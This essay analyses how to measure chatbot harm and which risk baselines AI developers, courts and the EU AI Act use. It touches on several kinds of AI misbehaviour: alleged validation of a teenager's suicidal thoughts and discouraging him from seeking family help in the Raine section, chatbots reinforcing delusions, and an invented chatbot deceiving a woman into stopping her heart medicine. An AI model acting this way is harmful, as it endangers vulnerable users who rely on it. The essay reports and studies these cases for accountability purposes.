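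Searching patients' notes for cases of harm wouldn't establish how often chatbots cause it. The notes mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or the doctor asked, so the true number could be much higher than 10. But some of the 10 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot, because people often find support for their delusions elsewhere. The search would also leave out patients whom a chatbot persuaded to seek treatment.

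Morrin and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, in which clinicians would file a short report whenever they suspected that a chatbot had played a part in an episode. Patients who agreed would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication, self-harm and compulsory treatment. The transcripts would need strict privacy rules, since they might contain some of the most personal things a patient has ever written.

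Reports of suspected cases, like reports of vaccine side effects, would give researchers only a count. To estimate the effect of chatbots, they would also need a comparison. They could compare each patient with herself, much as vaccine researchers compared the weeks soon after a vaccination with a later period. If chatbots trigger episodes, patients should have used them more just before an episode than at other times.

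This comparison removes stable differences between people, such as age and family history. But a developing illness can change how much someone uses a chatbot, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in the vaccine studies. A person who is becoming manic may sleep for three hours a night and spend the rest of the night using a chatbot. Her use would rise sharply before her admission to hospital even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

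Transcripts could help distinguish the two explanations because they record what came first. If a user had already described a fixed delusion before the chatbot agreed with it, the chatbot probably didn't start the delusion, though it may have strengthened it. If she mentioned a passing suspicion and became more certain each time the chatbot agreed, the evidence that the chatbot harmed her would be stronger. The order of events still wouldn't prove that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

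Morrin and colleagues also suggest measuring effects soon after a conversation. Researchers could ask users how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how strong their urge to continue is and how well they slept that night. Unlike psychotic episodes, a bad night's sleep is common enough for an ordinary trial to measure. If a chatbot caused 30% of users to sleep badly and the alternative caused 20% to, a trial would need about 390 people in each group by the same formula, or about 290 by a more exact version for common outcomes.

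These measures are useful only insofar as they predict serious harm, since a lively conversation with a friend can also keep someone awake and leave her surer of her opinions. Researchers would first have to use linked health records to check which early signs tend to come before a crisis. They could then run modest-sized trials to see whether changing a chatbot makes those signs less common.

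## Which baseline fits a developer's responsibility

A trial comparing two versions of a chatbot can show which one harms fewer people, but whether the company was wrong to release the worse one also depends on the standard the company had to meet. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, developers have mostly set that standard themselves. They usually compare a new model with what people could already do without it.

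### Marginal risk in safety frameworks

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess the marginal risk of models that anyone can download. Marginal risk here is how much such a model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older tools such as web search. The developer can't take the model back or easily monitor how people use it.

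Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. She looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states her assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. Those six didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

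The answer can differ a lot between threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models let unskilled people make them and defences were weak. Both judgements date from February 2024, and the first may no longer hold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

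Marginal risk has since become common in safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers these frameworks especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But the frameworks differ on what counts as an existing tool. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. The table shows five of the six, with the wording in force when the paper was written.

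| Framework | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 (biology threshold) | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (relaxing safeguards) | A competitor's model without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, February 2025 | A world without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools and information available now, including open models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
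| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (security levels) | Other public models with weaker security |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. But if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

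Anthropic, the sixth company, had a similar clause in its May 2025 policy. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk "would be small". In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

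### A trial with biology novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much language models help novices in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on tasks relevant to biosecurity. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

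Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without the models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned because so few people succeeded. They had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference therefore does not show that the models made no difference.

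Other results hint at a modest benefit. People with language models tended to get further through the tasks even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

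The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results, so the control group used the internet as it might have been without chatbots. The trial therefore fits OpenAI's 2021 baseline fairly well, but it is a poor match for frameworks that compare a new model with those already available.

It also can't show what any one developer added. People in the language model group could switch freely between three companies' models. If one company had withheld its models, they would presumably have used the other two. Each company's marginal risk could therefore be close to zero even if the three together had doubled the success rate.

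The trial also does not measure the risk from today's models, which are more capable than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models in the trial may have been more helpful than the public versions because they ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before participants began.

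### When the baseline moves

Suppose a developer may release any model that adds no more than 3 units of risk over its previous one, and each new model adds 2.

| Release | Risk added since the last release | Risk added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 2 | 10 |

Every release passes, although the total increase is more than three times the limit for a single release. If the same limit of 3 applied to the total since the start, the second release would fail.

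Imprecise tests make this worse. If each new generation of models made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, five generations would make them 5.4 times as likely (1.4⁵). A trial as small as Hong and colleagues' would probably fail to detect each increase, so a developer that treated "no significant difference from the last model" as a pass could release all five generations.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which one they use. Under a post-AI baseline, total risk can rise even if no company releases two models in a row, because each competitor's release raises the level from which the next company measures.

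A developer's marginal risk can also shrink as other developers become more dangerous. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that with three to ten leading developers, the risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another objects with a case of three developers who each pose an independent 80% risk of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about 31 times lower than the total. If each posed a 1% risk, each would add about a third of the total. A developer that poses an 80% risk could therefore cite a small marginal risk because its competitors are reckless too.

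The simplest remedy is a fixed reference date, such as 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold. Whether a model passes then depends on the last column of the table. Another remedy is to keep the moving baseline but also limit the total risk from all models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. This would require measuring the total, though, which no single company is well placed to do.

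A baseline fixed at 2021 could overstate the danger of a model released later, because defences can improve as well as attacks. The baseline also becomes harder to reproduce over time. Hong and colleagues could block AI tools in 2025, but they couldn't restore the websites of 2021, and in a few years it may be hard to find novices who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

The best defence of a moving baseline is that it describes the decision a developer faces. If a dangerous model is already free to download, restricting a similar one may protect nobody while inconveniencing everyone who wants it for something harmless. A cautious company that alone imposes burdensome restrictions may also lose customers to a careless one. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitive and that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors' models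 as the baseline.

They list three conditions that must hold for the reasoning to apply to deliberate misuse. Criminals must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last is the least likely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak. A company would also need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, which companies struggle to establish even for their own models.

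For accidental harm to users, the defence mostly fails. Suppose company A has 100 million users and its chatbot gives one dangerous reply a week per million users, while company B has 10 million users and its chatbot gives five per million. That makes 100 dangerous replies a week from A and 50 from B, or 150 in total. If A relaxes its safeguards to match B's, the total rises to 550. B's chatbot didn't endanger A's users, so A can't claim that they were already exposed. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out this change, provided the company applied it honestly.

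The condition about staying more protective than the competitor is a weaker safeguard. If A allowed four dangerous replies per million, it would still be safer than B, but the total would triple to 450. A company that promises only to be safer than its worst competitor can become less safe as that competitor does and still keep its promise.

### Causation in court

Courts have long dealt with similar problems. In civil injury claims, they usually apply the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Like the counterfactual account of harm, this test works poorly when something else would have caused the injury anyway.

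In the standard legal example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the but-for test neither person caused the damage. The owner would recover nothing, though she could have recovered if only one person had started a fire. American courts therefore commonly make an exception and treat each fire as a cause if it would have been sufficient by itself.

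Williams and colleagues extend the point to AI companies with an example about asbestos. A worker spends time at five companies' mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each company can say that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would still hold all five liable for failing to protect him. An AI company that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had weak ones might face the same reasoning, and its earlier safeguards would be evidence that it knew about the risk.

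Meta's 2025 framework contains a strict but-for test. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each release a model sufficient for the catastrophe, neither model reaches the threshold. Courts rejected that result for the two fires, and the test seems worse for a company deciding in advance, since the company can still prevent its own contribution.

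The law also has a version of the feasible safer design baseline. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The manufacturer doesn't have to eliminate all harm, but it can't escape liability by showing that customers are better off than they would be without the product. A car with an exploding fuel tank may be safer than a horse, but its design is still defective if a cheap shield would have prevented the explosion.

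The claimant still has to show that the better design would have prevented her injury. Engineers can test this for a fuel tank by crashing one car with each design, but for a chatbot they would have to know how one person would have responded to replies she never received.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design and negligence, among other claims. They alleged that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI could have designed it to end such conversations.

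In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

The two sides are largely arguing from different baselines. The son's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what would have happened with no chatbot. They make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but far from certain, because most people who have such thoughts don't die by suicide. The parents' claim about design compares ChatGPT with a version that would have behaved differently. His history matters to that comparison too, but so does evidence about how he responded to particular replies.

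Both sides can cite the 100 messages urging him to seek help. OpenAI can argue that its safeguards worked and that he chose to ignore them. His parents can reply that a system that detected the danger 100 times had as many chances to do something more effective. Which argument is stronger depends on whether a feasible change, such as ending the conversation or alerting a person, would have made a difference after the first few messages had failed.

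A civil court needs to find only that causation is more likely than not. This threshold gives odd results when the evidence is statistical. If a safer design would have prevented 40 of 100 similar deaths, but no one can tell which 40, the chance that it would have prevented any particular death is 40%, so all 100 families lose. If the figure were 60, all 100 would win. Transcripts are valuable in such a case because they may show which users got their plans from the chatbot and which already had them.

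California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which ordinarily still excludes harm that would have happened anyway. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California who shows that a product's design caused her injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The company has to explain why it rejected the alternatives, which is reasonable when only the company knows what it tested.

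Whether product law covers a chatbot's words is in dispute. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let design claims over the death of a 14-year-old boy proceed against Character.AI, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Settlements may compensate families, but they don't resolve causation. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, after the Raines' suit.

### Decisions a person "would not have otherwise taken"

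The structure of Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act suggests comparing a person's decision with the one they would otherwise have made, though the article doesn't mention a baseline. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the fines for breaking it since 2 August 2025.

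Tappin is right that "otherwise" could refer to several alternatives. But "thereby" links the decision to the impairment, and the impairment to the technique, so the most natural comparison is with the same system without the technique.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman that a supplement will replace her heart medicine and that only three bottles are left. She buys it and stops taking her tablets. If the baseline is a world without the chatbot, the company might escape the ban, because she might have made the same decision after seeing an equally dishonest advertisement. The company would not escape it if the baseline is the same chatbot without the false claims, since she would then have kept taking her tablets. The second baseline also makes more sense as law, because otherwise manipulation would become more acceptable wherever other sellers were already manipulating people.

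This reading would make the ban easier to enforce. A regulator could ask for a trial with harmless stakes in which a company's chatbot uses a suspect technique with some people and not with others. If 12% of people made a certain choice with the technique and 5% made it without, then at least 7 of every 12 people who made that choice with the technique would not have made it otherwise. The regulator would not need a survey of what people would have done without chatbots.

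Removing a suspect technique such as warmth or flattery isn't always simple, though, because a company could argue that the system without it is a different product. The regulator or a court would then have to decide how much of the system to keep fixed. The company couldn't settle the matter by pointing to its good intentions, because the Act covers techniques with the "effect" of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective.

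### Does a net benefit excuse a preventable harm?

A company whose chatbot helps more people than it hurts has a good argument against a ban. That argument is much weaker against a claim that the company should have changed the chatbot, because the people it helped are usually not the people it hurt. A hospital that saves a thousand patients a year still owes compensation to a patient whose surgeon carelessly removed the wrong kidney, because she gets nothing from the other patients' recoveries.

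The company might reply that a change would have taken help away from others. That is a serious argument, and assessing it requires numbers. In this invented example, a million distressed people use one of three versions of a chatbot.

| Version | Crises prevented | Crises caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Keeps talking but stops agreeing that things are hopeless | 47 | 2 | 45 |
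| Ends the conversation when a user mentions suicide | 30 | 2 | 28 |

All three versions are better than no chatbot, so the current version's net benefit isn't enough to decide which one to release. The second version avoids eight of the ten crises that the current one causes, but fails to prevent three of the fifty that the current one prevents. If the company had the second version ready and kept the current one, the fact that the current one leads to 40 fewer crises overall than no chatbot would be a poor justification.

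It is not enough to prove that some change would have saved a particular user, as the third version shows. It also prevents eight of the ten crises that the current version causes, so a family suing over one of those eight could truthfully say that it would have saved their child. But it leaves 20 other people without help that the current version would have given them. Courts that follow *Barker* can consider that loss, because the factors they weigh include an alternative design's drawbacks for the product and its users.

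Some people would still choose the third version over the current one, because they think it worse to cause a crisis than to fail to prevent one. The net figures assume that the two are equally bad. If causing a crisis counts for more than two and a half times as much, the third version comes out ahead of the current one:

30 − 2w > 50 − 10w, so w > 2.5

Here w is the weight on a caused crisis. The second version is better than the third at any weight, since it causes the same number of crises and prevents more. Much of the practical work in judging a company's responsibility is finding out whether there was a version that would have prevented more crises without causing more.

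Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework is not complete for deciding whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the marginal benefits against the marginal risk or count what is lost by withholding the model. A company that reports only marginal risk therefore leaves out the benefits. Reporting only a net benefit is also incomplete, because it leaves out the alternatives to the model.

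Net benefit also affects how society pays for harm that nobody could have prevented. In the 1980s, lawsuits over rare injuries were driving companies out of the American vaccine market, although the vaccines saved far more people than they hurt. In 1986, Congress responded with a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that pays injured people without making them prove fault. The vaccines' benefit was the reason to keep them on sale, but nobody treated it as a reason to deny the injured compensation. A similar fund for chatbots would be harder to run because a medical panel can list the injuries a vaccine is known to cause, but there is no comparable list for a conversation.

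### Who should choose the baseline

The company developing a model usually chooses the baseline, collects the data and judges the result. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to approve it. OpenAI would therefore be deciding whether a competitor had been careless enough to justify relaxing OpenAI's own safeguards.

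A company can benefit from the choice of baseline without falsifying anything. In the supplement case, it could say that its chatbot leaves 5 fewer people in 100 with a false belief than no chatbot would, and not mention that it had already tested a version that leaves another 5 fewer. An outsider could discover the omission only by learning that the other version existed.

Giving the whole job to a regulator would create a different problem, because regulators don't know which designs are feasible. It would be better for the company to list the versions it had tested and their results, and for an independent evaluator to choose the comparator from that list. The evaluator should also be able to ask for the no-use baseline, even though the company's logs can't supply it, because a government considering a ban needs that comparison. Courts can already do part of this by ordering a company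 to hand over its internal tests, but only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

Committing to a baseline in advance would prevent a company from choosing whichever one makes its results look best. It is also standard practice in risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies or analyses any risks.

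The biology trial shows that such a commitment can leave some room for correction. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started. After the study ended, they lowered the threshold for success on one task because the original had proved unrealistic under the trial's conditions. They reported the change and made it before they knew who was in which group, so readers can be fairly confident that it wasn't made to favour one group.

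Developers' safety frameworks offer less protection, because a company can rewrite them at any time. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later wordings. One framework's threshold originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" to do so, which means the threshold is met only after the acceleration has happened. xAI's framework originally accepted a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. That was a lax standard, but anyone with the test could check it. A later version refers instead to criteria for acceptable risk with a margin of security, which outsiders can check only if xAI also publishes the numbers.

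A developer can have good reasons to revise its framework. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the critical level, and The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it. A company that has just learned that its safeguards were inadequate should change its rules. But because the old rules are most inconvenient to the company at that moment, it should also publish how the new model would have fared under them.

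For the supplement chatbot, a useful commitment might fit on a page. Before testing a new version, the company would name the outcome it will measure (a false belief one week later) and two comparators (the safest version it has tested and whatever users would do without the chatbot). It would also set the largest acceptable increase in false beliefs over each comparator, measured from a fixed date, and say what it will do if the new version exceeds either limit. It would give the page to someone who could later confirm that nobody had changed it. The company might still choose poor comparators, but critics could object before the release, when the company could still correct them.
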